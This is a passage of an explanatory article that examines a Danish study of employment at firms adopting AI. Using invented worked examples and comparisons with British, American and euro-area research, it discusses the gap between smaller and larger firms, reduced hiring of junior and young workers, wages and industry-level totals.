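In an appendix, Bonin and colleagues ran their analysis on annual balance-sheet data. The confidence bands, which show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, extended from roughly −8% to +5%. This range includes a substantial fall in employment, no change and a moderate rise, so the annual data neither confirm nor contradict the monthly result.

The authors write that all the results they report fall within these bands. This is true of the 6% fall after two years but not of an 11% fall. Timing probably explains the discrepancy. According to the June slides, balance-sheet data were available only until 2024, and the gap reached 11% in late 2025. If the September paper used the same years, its annual data ended before the gap was widest.

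An annual average also makes a growing gap look smaller than it is by the end of the year. If the gap widened evenly from zero at the start of 2023 to 6% at the end of 2024, it would average 1.5% over 2023 and 4.5% over 2024. The bands extend about 6.5 percentage points either side of their midpoint, so an effect of 4.5% would be indistinguishable from zero. The payroll records cover most of another year, and by the end of that period the gap was more than 9%.

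Monthly data also make it easier to judge a firm's trend. Annual data provide only two figures for 2021 and 2022, and a straight line fits any two points exactly. If a firm had 40 FTEs in 2021 and 42 in 2022, we can't tell whether it grew steadily or took on several people at once for a large contract. Monthly data provide 24 figures, in which steady growth appears as a slope and a large contract as a jump, possibly followed by a drop when the work ended. The researchers can see how closely the firm followed its trend before 2023, and therefore how surprising a later departure from it is.

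Annual accounts can also combine months before and after a firm started using AI. If a firm's accounting year ends in June and it began using AI in January 2023, its accounts for that year cover six months without AI and six months with it. The researchers can separate these two periods using monthly payrolls.

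## How large is the gap, and why only in smaller firms?

The employment gap was close to zero before 2023 and then widened at a roughly steady pace. Bonin and colleagues report a gap of 6% after two years and 11% in late 2025. A firm that would otherwise have had 50 full-time jobs would have three fewer after two years and five or six fewer by late 2025.

The gap widened gradually, as it would if adopters left some vacancies unfilled, because firms that shrink this way have to wait for people to leave. One round of cuts when adopters started using AI would have opened the gap within a few months, after which it would have stayed about the same. But a pre-trend that is too steep would also make the gap widen gradually, because a firm would fall further below it every year, whatever it did with AI.

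A gap of 6% after two years means average growth of a quarter of a percentage point a month. At that rate, the gap would have been about 9% at the end of 2025, which is less than the reported figure. Either the gap grew faster in 2025 or it opened only some way into 2023, although rounding may explain part of the difference. Faster growth would make sense if AI played a part, because the tools were much better by 2025 and firms that began with one use had had time to add others.

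### Smaller and large adopters

The average combines very different results for smaller and larger firms. By late 2025, employment at adopters with fewer than 100 FTEs was about 16 log points, or 15%, below its pre-trend. Employment at large adopters was "statistically flat", meaning the researchers could not distinguish it from its pre-trend, though it may still have been slightly higher or lower. The difference is slightly surprising because large firms are the most likely to use AI.

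The average fall of 11%, or 11.7 log points, is possible only if smaller firms have most of the weight in it. If smaller adopters were 16 log points below trend and large adopters were exactly on it, smaller adopters must have had 73% of the weight (11.7 ÷ 16). That is easy to believe if every firm counts equally, because most firms are small, but very hard to believe if firms are weighted by number of staff.

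Suppose 100 firms adopted AI. On their pre-trends, 73 of them would have 30 FTEs each and the other 27 would have 400 each. If the smaller firms are 14.8% below their pre-trends and the large firms are on theirs, the average gap across firms is 11%, but the firms' combined employment is only 2.5% below its pre-trend. The 11% is therefore an average that counts each adopting firm equally, not the shortfall in their total employment.

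This is only a rough check on the published figures. The 16 log points in the paper's introduction are measured from the smaller adopters' own pre-trends, while the 11% is relative to non-adopters.

With a single cutoff, we also learn little about where the gap is widest among the smaller firms. A design studio with 12 people and a factory with 95 both count as smaller adopters. We can't conclude that anything changes when a firm reaches 100 employees. The researchers may have chosen that cutoff because it is close to the size at which Statistics Denmark stops sampling and surveys every firm.

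### Which of the smaller firms fell behind

An average shortfall of 15% could mean, for example, that every smaller adopter is 15% below its pre-trend, or that most are on trend while a few have collapsed. To see how the shortfall was spread across firms, Bonin and colleagues compared the whole distribution of growth, relative to pre-trends, at smaller adopters and smaller non-adopters. The idea is to rank the adopters from furthest above trend to furthest below, rank the non-adopters the same way, and compare firms at the same position in the two rankings.

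Near the top of the rankings, adopters and non-adopters grew by similar amounts. At the median and below, adopters grew significantly less. The very lowest positions seem to follow the same pattern, but the margins of error there are too wide to be sure. Wide margins are common at the bottom of such a ranking, where one firm may have lost its main customer and another may be closing down.

For example, using invented figures, the tenth-best firm out of 100 might be 20% above its pre-trend in both groups, while the fiftieth might be 2% below among non-adopters and 20% below among adopters. If there is no gap at the top, the gap further down has to be larger than the average. If the top quarter of smaller adopters had no gap, the other three quarters would have to be about 21 log points (19%) behind on average to produce the overall gap of 16 log points.

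So neither a handful of failing firms nor a uniform slowdown produced the result. A plausible explanation is that a firm with more orders than it can handle needs more people with or without AI, while a firm with flat sales can use AI to avoid replacing someone who leaves. But the comparison is between positions in two rankings, and a firm could have ranked differently without AI. If AI had helped some firms grow very quickly and held back hiring at others that would have grown quickly without it, the tops of the two rankings could still look alike.

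### The June estimates

In June, Bonin and colleagues gave three versions of their main estimate, which differ in how much weight each firm gets. The table shows them beside the September figures.

| Version of the study | Weighting | Employment gap |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Survey weights, to represent all firms the survey covers | about 8% over two years |
| June 2026 | More weight on non-adopters that resemble adopters | about 14% |
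| June 2026 | More weight on firms with more FTEs | "same qualitative pattern" |
| September 2026 | Main estimate | about 6% after two years, about 11% by late 2025 |

The 14% comes from entropy balancing, a method that Jens Hainmueller published in 2012. The researchers gave extra weight to the non-adopters most like the adopters. Suppose adopters averaged 65 employees before 2023, while half of the non-adopters had 20 employees and half had 80. If the firms with 80 get three quarters of the weight, the non-adopters' average is also 65. The researchers matched the two groups on size, total wage bill, hours worked and average hourly wage.

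The estimated gap grew from 8% to 14% when the researchers gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters, so those firms must have done better, relative to their trends, than non-adopters in general. This is evidence against the simple explanation that larger and better-paying firms were all having a hard time after 2022. If they had been, comparing adopters with similar firms would have made the gap smaller. But changing only the weights nearly doubled the estimate, so we shouldn't read much into whether the true gap in late 2025 was 11% or, say, 8% or 15%.

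The employment-weighted version is harder to reconcile with the September paper. This version counts a firm with 1,000 FTEs 50 times as much as a firm with 20. If large adopters were on trend, most of the gap should have disappeared, just as it shrank from 11% to 2.5% in the example with 100 firms. Yet according to the slides, the weighted results show the same pattern as the main estimate.

The phrase might describe a much smaller fall, since the slides give no figure. The researchers also changed their trend period and industry comparison between June and September, and large adopters may have looked worse under the earlier method. Or large non-adopters may have risen above their trends, so that large adopters fell behind them even though they stayed on theirs. The September abstract counts against this last explanation, because it attributes the whole gap to smaller adopters. Neither the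 slides nor the September introduction shows which explanation is right. The question matters because the employment weights are the closest thing in the earlier version to a test of the later version's central result.

### Small firms in other data

If AI adoption goes with lower employment at small firms in Denmark, surveys of small firms elsewhere might show the same. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026) provide the closest comparison in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (small and medium-sized enterprises). They added questions about AI to a British Chambers of Commerce survey in January 2026, and 561 of the 672 firms that responded had between one and 250 employees. Just over half of the firms used AI. The researchers separated 298 firms that used only generic tools, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, from 65 that had bespoke systems.

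The survey asked firms using AI whether the size of their workforce had changed over the past 12 months "as a direct result of AI". About a fifth of those with bespoke systems reported a decrease, compared with 3% of those with only generic tools. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for firm size, industry, region and growth prospects. But 95% of AI-using SMEs reported no change in workforce size, according to *Major jump in tech adoption*, a summary from ISER, the University of Essex institute that published the paper.

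These cuts are far too small to match the Danish gap. A fifth of 65 firms and 3% of the other 298 reduced their staff, which is roughly 22 of the 363 AI users, or 6%. Even if each had cut a tenth of its workforce, the average AI user would have lost only 0.6% of its staff in a year. Over three years, that would be less than 2%, compared with about 15% at smaller Danish adopters.

The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. A firm that had been on course to grow from 20 people to 23 but stayed at 20 could truthfully answer that AI had not changed the size of its workforce. In the Danish study, the same firm would be 13% below its pre-trend. Managers may also fail to connect a vacancy they never advertised with a tool they bought the year before. And British firms have had less time to respond, because only 23% of those in the chambers' survey used AI in 2023. But we would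 also expect the British answers if AI had little to do with the Danish gap, and we can't tell from this kind of survey which explanation is right.

Twelve of the British firms reported that AI did at least as much of their work as people did. They were smaller than the other AI users, and none had cut staff because of AI. Five of the 12 expected AI to increase their headcount over the next year, compared with 4% of the other users. Bharier and colleagues think these firms have built their operations around AI from the outset. Danish firms of this type would probably be near the top of the growth ranking, which might help to explain why fast-growing adopters keep up with non-adopters, although 12 firms are too few to show this.

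Gusto, a company that sells payroll software, analyzed payroll data from more than 400,000 small American businesses in *The Reality of AI's Impact on Small Businesses*. The share of AI-exposed work at these businesses hardly changed between January 2023 (16.4%) and November 2025 (16.3%). In Denmark, by contrast, adopters' employment fell furthest in exposed occupations.

The two findings are compatible, because Gusto's figure covers businesses with and without AI. Suppose a tenth of them, of average size, adopted AI in 2023 and then lost a quarter of their exposed jobs, while nothing else changed. The exposed share across all the businesses would fall only from 16.4% to about 16.1%, and a little extra hiring at the rest could hide that drop. To detect such a change, researchers need to know which firms adopted AI, as they do in the Danish data.

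### Possible reasons for the difference

In the introduction to the September paper, Bonin and colleagues report the difference between smaller and large adopters but give no reason for it. They find that large adopters shifted employment from AI-exposed occupations to others while their total headcount stayed on trend. This suggests that large firms find it easier to move people, or at least vacancies, to other kinds of work, though the researchers don't offer this explanation themselves.

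For example, a wholesaler with 300 employees that needs two fewer invoice clerks can retrain two for sales, or wait until two leave and hire warehouse workers instead, while a wholesaler with 15 employees may have no other job to fill that year. The British survey gives this idea some support. Firms with bespoke AI had about three times the odds of having restructured job roles, and firms that had restructured were much more likely to have reduced their staff. Of the firms that planned to invest in AI training, 14% expected AI to reduce their headcount over the next year, compared with 4% of firms with no such plans. We might expect the opposite if small firms mostly used training to move people into new roles. But only 39 of the firms had 250 or more employees, so the survey can't show whether large firms are any better at moving people into new roles.

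Other jobs are only useful if there is enough work in them, which depends on sales. Bharier and colleagues suggest that productivity gains lead to less expansion at most SMEs than at the large American firms in an earlier study by Hampole and colleagues, which would make job losses more visible among SMEs. They offer this as a possible explanation but do not test it. It is plausible for a firm whose customers all live in one town, or one that can't borrow enough to open a second branch. Small firms in the euro area depend more on bank loans than large firms do, according to *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues.

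On the other hand, if AI lets both small and large firms cut their prices, the small ones should have more room to grow. A small firm usually has a tiny share of its market, so it can double its sales by winning customers from its rivals. That is harder for a firm that already serves a third of the country. Gusto found that when the AI-exposed share of a small business's workforce was ten percentage points higher, its monthly revenue six months later was about 2.2% higher, or roughly $53,800 a year for a typical firm. However, a business with many exposed jobs doesn't necessarily use AI, and businesses with many such jobs, such as consultancies, may have had a better few years than cafés for other reasons.

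Small firms might also use AI more intensively. Ramp, an American company that sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, argues in *Companies hire more after AI adoption* that small businesses are less likely to use AI but use it more intensively when they do, perhaps because they have no engineering or finance team of their own. In such a business, AI might do the work of the first bookkeeper the firm would otherwise have hired.

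The European evidence points weakly in the same direction. Ferrando and colleagues used a survey of around 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries, which do not include Denmark. In December 2025, 87% of firms with at least 250 employees and 60% of micro firms, the smallest group, used AI to some degree. About 7 to 8% of firms in every size class described their use as significant. Among firms that used AI at all, that is about 9% of the large ones and 12% of the smallest. This modest difference can't by itself explain why employment fell 15% behind in one group and stayed on trend in the other.

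The argument is more convincing when it concerns how much of the firm AI affects. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales or accounting. One function is a much larger part of a small firm than of a large one. If AI halved the work of bookkeeping, a ten-person firm with two bookkeepers would need one fewer, a 10% cut in its staff. A firm with 500 employees and ten bookkeepers would need five fewer, a 1% cut, which would be too small to distinguish from its ordinary hires and departures. Both firms would give the same answer to the Danish survey's yes-or-no question.

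This explanation seems the most likely, because it doesn't require small and large firms to behave differently. It could also be checked. If it is right, large adopters that use AI in many parts of the business should show a gap too, and smaller adopters that use it for one minor task should not.

The British results raise some doubt, though. If most of the smaller Danish adopters had only a chatbot, a 15% shortfall would be hard to reconcile with the 3% of generic users in Britain that reported any cut. But the early Danish adopters may have used AI more deeply, since workflow automation and machine learning were the most common uses in 2023.

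The small adopters were also more unusual than the large ones, since AI was still rare among small firms in 2023. A large firm that started using AI that year was doing what many of its peers did, while a small one may have had a manager with a strong interest in technology or a pressing need to save money. Bharier and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the British firms, some of which may have chosen bespoke AI because they already planned to cut staff. The difference by size could partly reflect which small firms adopted AI so early.

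Finally, small firms' trends are less reliable. Three hires in 2022 would increase the staff of a 12-person firm by a quarter, but that of a 500-person firm by less than 1%, and few small firms could keep growing that fast. This would create a gap only if such jumps were more common among the smaller adopters than among the smaller non-adopters.

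## Which workers are no longer hired?

Employment at adopters fell behind because they hired fewer people, not because more of their staff left. Bonin and colleagues found the clearest sign of this among staff with less than two years' tenure, whose number fell about 28 log points, or 24%, below trend, more than twice the fall in total employment. The workforce also became measurably older.

If adopters had dismissed long-serving staff and kept recruiting as usual, they would have had about as many newcomers as before. But a firm that fires its newest employees first also ends up with few recent hires, so tenure data can't rule out every kind of dismissal. To tell reduced hiring from dismissals of new staff, researchers have to count hires and separations directly. In the June version, Bonin and colleagues estimated each separately and concluded that the firms had adjusted through hiring.

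### How fewer hires can open the gap

Suppose a firm has 50 full-time jobs. Until 2023, it stays that size because ten people leave each year and it hires ten. Newcomers are the most likely to leave. Of the ten people hired in one year, three leave during the next year and two the year after. Among the 33 people who have been there longer, five leave each year. From 2023, the firm cuts its hiring by a quarter, to 7.5 full-time jobs a year. It fires nobody, and everyone is as likely to leave as before.

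| Invented firm (full-time jobs) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers during the year | 10 | 10 | 9.25 | 8.75 |
| Hires during the year | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Staff with under two years' tenure, at year's end | 17 | 14.5 | 12.75 | 12.75 |
| Staff with longer tenure, at year's end | 33 | 33 | 33 | 31.75 |
| All staff, at year's end | 50 | 47.5 | 45.75 | 44.5 |

After three years, the firm has 11% fewer staff overall and 25% fewer staff with under two years' tenure, close to the Danish figures of 11% and 24%. Other turnover rates would give somewhat different results, but the example shows that the two Danish declines could both occur without any dismissals. Employees might hardly notice, since they would see only two or three fewer new colleagues a year.

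The workforce also ages. If workers with under two years' tenure average 30 years old and the rest average 45, the average age of the firm's staff rises from 39.9 to 40.7, on top of any ageing in the population.

The number of leavers falls from 10 to 8.75 a year because the firm has fewer people who could leave, especially newcomers. So if a real adopter cut hiring and its number of separations stayed the same, its staff would be leaving at a higher rate than before. An unchanged number of separations is therefore slightly weaker evidence against layoffs than it seems.

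In the example, a single cut in hiring produces a gap of 8.5% after two years, which then begins to level off, but the Danish gap was about 6% after two years and kept widening. To match the Danish pattern, the firm would have to reduce its hiring in steps, for example to 9 people in 2023, 8 in 2024 and 6.5 in 2025. If the Danish adopters had turnover similar to the example firm's, they were probably still reducing their hiring in 2025.

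### Exposed jobs and other jobs

In AI-exposed occupations, employment at adopters fell about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. These figures produce an overall gap of 11% if about 22% of adopters' jobs are in exposed occupations. A typical adopter that would have had 50 jobs would then be missing almost three of its 11 exposed jobs and almost three of its 39 other jobs. This calculation is rough, because averages across firms needn't add up exactly, but it suggests that about half of the missing jobs are in occupations whose work AI is less able to do.

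AI may have reduced hiring in the less exposed occupations too, since it can do some of their work. A firm that employs fewer designers may also need fewer people to manage them or answer the phone. Or the firm may have grown more slowly for a reason unrelated to AI, which would have reduced hiring in exposed occupations as well. If that reason affected all occupations equally, the fall specific to exposed occupations would be about 19%, since 0.75 ÷ 0.93 is 0.81.

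Jobs exposed to AI declined sharply at smaller firms that adopted AI, and this decline accounted for the overall result. Total employment at large adopters stayed on trend but shifted from exposed occupations to others.

A large adopter may be no more promising than a small one for someone looking for work in an exposed occupation. Suppose an engineering company with 400 employees hires ten site supervisors instead of replacing ten drafting technicians who leave. Its headcount stays the same, but newly trained drafting technicians have ten fewer jobs to apply for. So the lack of a gap at large adopters doesn't mean they kept hiring the same kinds of people.

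In the June version, when Bonin and colleagues gave larger firms more weight, the pattern by age, education and occupation was much the same as in their main results. Large adopters could have produced that pattern by changing whom they hired, even if they hired as many people as before.

### Age and education

In June, the fall was concentrated among workers under 30 and the highly educated. The September paper similarly finds a sharper fall among young, university-educated workers.

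We would expect a cut in hiring to produce some of the age difference even if employers ignored age, because young people make up a large share of new hires. Suppose that in the invented firm, 60% of staff with under two years' tenure are under 30, compared with 10% of everyone else. The firm then cuts its hiring by a quarter without changing the mix of people it hires. After three years, it has 20% fewer staff under 30 and 8% fewer aged 30 or over. To find out whether adopters have turned away from young applicants in particular, we would need to know whether young people make up a smaller share of their new hires than before.

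Education is harder to explain in this way, because even if new recruits are better educated than long-serving staff, the gap is probably too small to produce a marked difference. A more likely reason is that many jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and accounting, usually require a degree. If so, the results for education and occupation are largely the same finding.

Workers with a long higher education are also a small group. They made up only 12% of the workers in the June sample, or about six people in a firm of 50. Even if half of them were missing, that would account for only three of the five or six jobs the firm in the example is short. So the fall may be steepest among highly educated workers while many of the people adopters didn't hire had less education.

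The June slides are also unclear about what kind of exposure matters. One slide's heading refers to "AI-substitutable jobs", in which AI can replace the worker, but the text below it refers to "highly augmentation exposed occupations", in which AI would normally help the worker. The difference is important for anyone choosing a career, and an American study has better evidence on it.

### Young workers in American payrolls

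*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 version follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work large language models could do, as rated by Eloundou and colleagues, and compares employment in these groups for workers of different ages.

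Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15%. Among experienced workers, there was no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations.

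As in Denmark, the difference came from hiring. Both hiring and separations had slowed across the American labour market since 2022. Among young workers, the hiring rate in the most exposed occupations fell further behind the rate in the least exposed ones. The decline in separation rates was no smaller in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, so layoffs can't explain why the exposed group did worse.

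The American shortfall of 19% equals the Danish figure for exposed jobs relative to other jobs at adopters, but the two figures cover different workers and firms. The Danish figure covers workers of all ages at firms that use AI, while the American one covers only 22- to 25-year-olds, at firms with and without AI, because ADP's records don't show which employers use it. If American firms without AI had hired as usual, the shortfall at those with AI would have to be larger than 19%.

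Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in different occupations, using the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with the AI model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. Greater use of AI as a helper had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth about 2 points higher. If Denmark is similar, the fall at firms that adopted AI should be concentrated in jobs where AI replaces work, as the slide's heading suggests.

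Part of the American result may come from a weak market for graduates in general. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for the youngest group was about 18 percentage points, but it fell to 9 once they allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Allowing for education may also remove some of the effect of AI, though, because AI is best at handling the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The same problem could affect the Danish study, since adopters employ more educated workers than non-adopters.

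The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In a national household survey, the gap for the youngest workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was only 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, and could have been zero. The comparable gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points. The Danish researchers avoid much of this problem by weighting their survey.

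The American gap appears in data tilted towards large firms, while the Danish employment gap comes entirely from smaller ones. These findings are compatible because the American researchers measured employment in exposed occupations. Employment in those occupations also declined at large Danish adopters relative to their other jobs. In both countries, a large firm could stop hiring young analysts and still keep its total headcount on trend.

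### Junior staff at American firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) has a design closer to the Danish study's, because it compares firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not. It combines LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements. The version they presented at Stanford in September 2025 covered about 285,000 American firms and 62 million workers, and their May 2026 version covered 281,111 firms.

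The Danmarks Nationalbank study looked for employers that had advertised for someone to introduce AI, because it had no official survey of which firms used it. It searched almost 200 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", which gave about 603,000 matches. From these, a language model picked out 131,845 advertisements for people who would build generative AI into the firm's own work. The 10,433 firms that had posted at least one of these advertisements counted as adopters.

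Junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Employment of more senior staff did not diverge in this way. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found a relative fall of about 9% when they compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm, such as the loss of a big customer.

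The fall in junior employment was also concentrated in occupations exposed to AI. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment in highly exposed jobs at adopters declined by about 7 log points relative to junior employment in jobs with little exposure. Adopters' advertisements for junior staff also became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do, even within the same occupation, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. For example, a junior accountant's job might still exist but involve less data entry.

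In the October 2025 version of their paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated that adopters hired 5.0 fewer junior workers per quarter than if they had followed the other firms, and that 1.8 fewer left. The firm in the table also had fewer hires and fewer leavers.

The American adopters were probably more committed to AI than many of the Danish ones. A Danish firm only had to report using one of the listed technologies to count as an adopter, while an American firm had to advertise for someone to put AI into use. Only 3.7% of the American firms qualified, while 15% of the surveyed Danish firms used AI in 2023. The American comparison group included firms whose staff used chatbots on their own initiative, which probably makes the measured difference between adopters and other firms too small.

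These firms were also large, averaging 546 employees compared with 108 at other firms, but a few very large employers raise that average a lot. The median adopter in the October version had only about 82 employees, so many of the American adopters were roughly the size of the smaller adopters in Denmark. Since the published estimates combine firms of all sizes, we can't tell whether junior employment fell more at small or large ones.

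The two studies also measure education differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger ranked universities by prestige and found the steepest relative falls among juniors from the middle of the ranking, with smaller falls at the top and bottom. The Danish result compares people with more and less education, so the American pattern neither supports nor contradicts it. Junior workers and young workers aren't quite the same group, because the company that supplied the American data based seniority on job, work history and age, whereas the Danish groups depend on age alone.

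### Why firms might hire less before AI can do the work

Junior employment in the United States started to fall in the first quarter of 2023, months after ChatGPT came out. Few firms could have reorganised their work around it so quickly. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later.

Their earlier version contains a simple model of this. A firm hires people as long as the last person adds at least as much value as he or she costs. In the first period, that cost is the wage w plus the cost of recruitment c. If the firm expects to dismiss the person in the next period, it must also allow for the cost of dismissal φ, multiplied by a discount factor β slightly below one because the cost comes later:

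cost of hiring someone the firm expects to dismiss = w + c + βφ

Suppose a junior employee earns $50,000 a year and costs $5,000 to recruit and $20,000 to dismiss. With β at 0.95, hiring that person costs the firm $55,000 if it expects to keep them and $74,000 if it expects to dismiss them. The firm would therefore hire someone who adds $65,000 of value only if it expected to keep them. If it expects AI to take over the work later, it hires fewer people today, even though AI has not yet taken over any of that work.

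This would explain why firms adjusted through hiring, but Hosseini and Lichtinger could not test it directly. If it is right and firms have overestimated what AI will do for them, some of the missing junior jobs could come back. The effect should also be weaker in Denmark, where employers can dismiss workers more easily than in many European countries and so have less reason to hold back on hiring because of what might happen later. The Danish gap also widened gradually, which looks more like firms adjusting as they learned to use AI than a sudden change in expectations.

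### Why wages showed no response

If employers want fewer people in exposed occupations, we might expect pay in those occupations to weaken. Bonin and colleagues found no wage response at firms that adopted AI, and in June the result was the same under all three weightings. But they noted in the June slides that their comparison can't detect a wage change that affects a whole occupation.

Two hypothetical advertising agencies each pay designers 250 kroner an hour. One adopts AI and hires fewer designers, as do many similar firms. More designers are then looking for work, so the going rate falls to 240 kroner. The agency without AI has no reason to pay more, so designers at both agencies earn 4% less. Because the two agencies still pay the same, a study that compares firms within an industry would find no effect on wages.

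A firm's average wage can also change because the mix of its staff changes. In the 50-person firm, suppose staff with under two years' tenure earn 200 kroner an hour and everyone else earns 260. When the firm hires fewer newcomers, its average wage rises from about 240 to 243 kroner, or 1.3%, although nobody has had a raise. Pay for people doing the same job could therefore fall slightly while the average stays flat. If the missing recruits were well-paid graduates, the bias would be smaller or go the other way.

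The American payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is better suited to finding a wage change across an occupation, because it compares occupations instead of firms. It found little difference in base pay growth between more and less exposed jobs. The researchers also checked whether a changing mix of staff had distorted the averages. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay rose somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, though not especially for the young. Starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure.

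The salary data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so employers could have cut total pay without changing salaries. Salaries also tend to adjust slowly. AI can push pay in either direction. If it takes over a bookkeeper's routine entries, the remaining work requires more expertise and may pay better, but if it takes over the difficult judgments, more people can do the job and pay may fall. These two effects could cancel out. For now, the American figures are better evidence than the Danish ones that salaries in exposed occupations have changed little, but they come from a labour market where employers set pay very differently.

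## Why does the gap not show in Denmark's total employment?

The adopters that fell behind employ too few people to change the national total noticeably. Bonin and colleagues also found that industries more exposed to AI lost employment, but they attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to firms adopting AI.

### How many jobs are missing

Suppose Denmark has 1,200 smaller adopters that would have had 30 full-time jobs each if their earlier trends had continued. These numbers are invented but plausible, since about 2,750 of the firms the survey represents used AI in 2023, including large firms and firms that had started earlier. The 1,200 firms would have had 36,000 jobs in total, equal to about 1.5% of the 2,383,645 workers reported in the June slides for Danish firms with ten or more employees.

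If the adopting firms are 15% below their pre-adoption trends, about 5,400 jobs are missing, or 0.2% of total employment. With twice as many smaller adopters, the shortfall would still be under half a per cent. If national employment were growing by 1% a year, it would grow by 0.2% in less than three months. In the national total alone, such a shortfall would look the same as a slightly weak quarter.

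Most people who work at adopters probably work at large ones, where employment stayed on trend. Large firms were more likely to use AI in 2023, and each has many more employees than a small firm.

The missing jobs are also few compared with the number of people who change jobs anyway. In the invented firm with 50 jobs, a fifth of the staff left and were replaced each year, and 7.5 fewer hires over three years led to 5.5 fewer jobs. At the same ratio, 5,400 missing jobs would mean about 7,400 missing hires, or 2,500 a year. If every Danish firm replaced a fifth of its staff each year, they would make almost 480,000 hires, so the adopters' cutback would remove about one hire in 200. Bonin and colleagues similarly wrote in June that AI was apparently spreading slowly enough, relative to ordinary job changes, for workers to find jobs elsewhere.

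### Exposed industries

National employment might hide larger changes in the industries where AI is most common. To look for them, the researchers added up firms' results by industry. The June slides describe how they did this in the earlier version. They took each firm's departure from its own trend and averaged these departures across the firms in an industry, using weights. They then measured how exposed each industry was:

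s(i) = employment at 2023 adopters in industry i ÷ total employment in industry i, both in January 2023

If 2,000 of an industry's 10,000 workers work at 2023 adopters, its exposure is 0.2. An industry's exposure depends on which firms adopted AI and how big they were, whereas an occupation's exposure depends on its tasks. One large adopter can make an industry highly exposed even if no other firm in it uses AI.

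The regression resembles the one for firms:

ẽ(i, t) = α(i) + μ(t) + Σ γ(τ) × s(i) × 1[t = τ] + ε(i, t)

Here ẽ(i, t) is the industry's departure from its trend in month t, α(i) is a constant for each industry and μ(t) is a constant for each month. January 2023 is again the reference month. Each γ measures how much further an industry falls below trend when its exposure is higher. For example, if γ were −0.10 in some month, an industry with an exposure of 0.2 would be 2 log points further below trend than one with no adopters. The researchers gave larger industries more weight.

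In September, Bonin and colleagues reported that AI-exposed industries "do shed employment". If they measured this against trend, as they did in June, an exposed industry may still be adding jobs, but more slowly than before.

Exposed industries can also lose jobs without reducing total employment. Suppose 100 designers who would have joined advertising agencies go to work for hotel chains instead. Advertising ends up 100 jobs below its trend and hotels 100 above theirs, a gap of 200 jobs, but the same number of people are working. The June slides mention relative employment growth in "non-AI industries", which fits this pattern but could have other causes.

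The regression could also miss a nationwide fall in employment. If AI had reduced employment by 1% in every industry, the monthly constants would absorb the whole fall and γ would be zero. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026), a staff note from Australia's central bank, raises the same problem with comparisons between occupations and recommends also looking at national totals.

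### Separating adoption from industry decline

An exposed industry can fall below trend because it has many adopters and they do worse than their competitors, or because all kinds of firms in it are doing badly. If a is the average departure from trend at adopters, n is the average at the industry's other firms, and each firm counts in proportion to its employment, then:

industry's departure from trend = n + s × (a − n)

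The last term is the part that comes from adopters falling behind their competitors. The first is how the other firms are doing. In an invented example, advertising and hotels would each have had 10,000 jobs if every firm had stayed on trend:

| Invented example | Advertising | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected jobs at adopters | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual jobs at adopters | 4,450 | 950 |
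| Expected jobs at other firms | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Actual jobs at other firms | 4,700 | 9,000 |
| Jobs missing in the whole industry | 850 | 50 |

Advertising is missing 800 more jobs than hotels. In both industries, adopters were five percentage points further below trend than other firms (11% compared with 6% in advertising, and 5% compared with zero in hotels).

Now suppose adopters had done only as badly as the other firms in their own industry. Advertising would be missing 600 jobs and hotels none. So 600 of the 800 missing jobs, or three quarters, are missing because the advertising industry as a whole did badly. The other 200 are missing because adopters did worse than their competitors.

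The September paper's decomposition gives the same split. About a quarter of the relationship between exposure and employment comes from adoption, and about three quarters comes from what the researchers call composition, meaning that exposed industries contain more firms that are shrinking anyway. The example is simplified, and the researchers' formula may divide the relationship differently.

This result doesn't weaken the firm-level estimate, which compares firms within the same industry. In the example, the researchers would find a gap of about five percentage points in both industries. But someone who compared only the two industries and attributed the whole difference to AI adoption would overstate its role by a factor of four.

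We should expect the adoption part to be small, given the results by firm size. An industry's exposure depends mainly on its large adopters, because they have most of the jobs. If employment at those firms stays on trend, even a highly exposed industry loses few jobs through adoption.

AI may also have contributed to the other three quarters. If companies start translating their own documents with a chatbot, every translation agency loses work, including those that use no AI themselves. The agencies would all shrink together, and the decomposition would count this as composition. It would count a slump caused by high interest rates the same way, so we can't tell from the split how much of the general decline came from AI.

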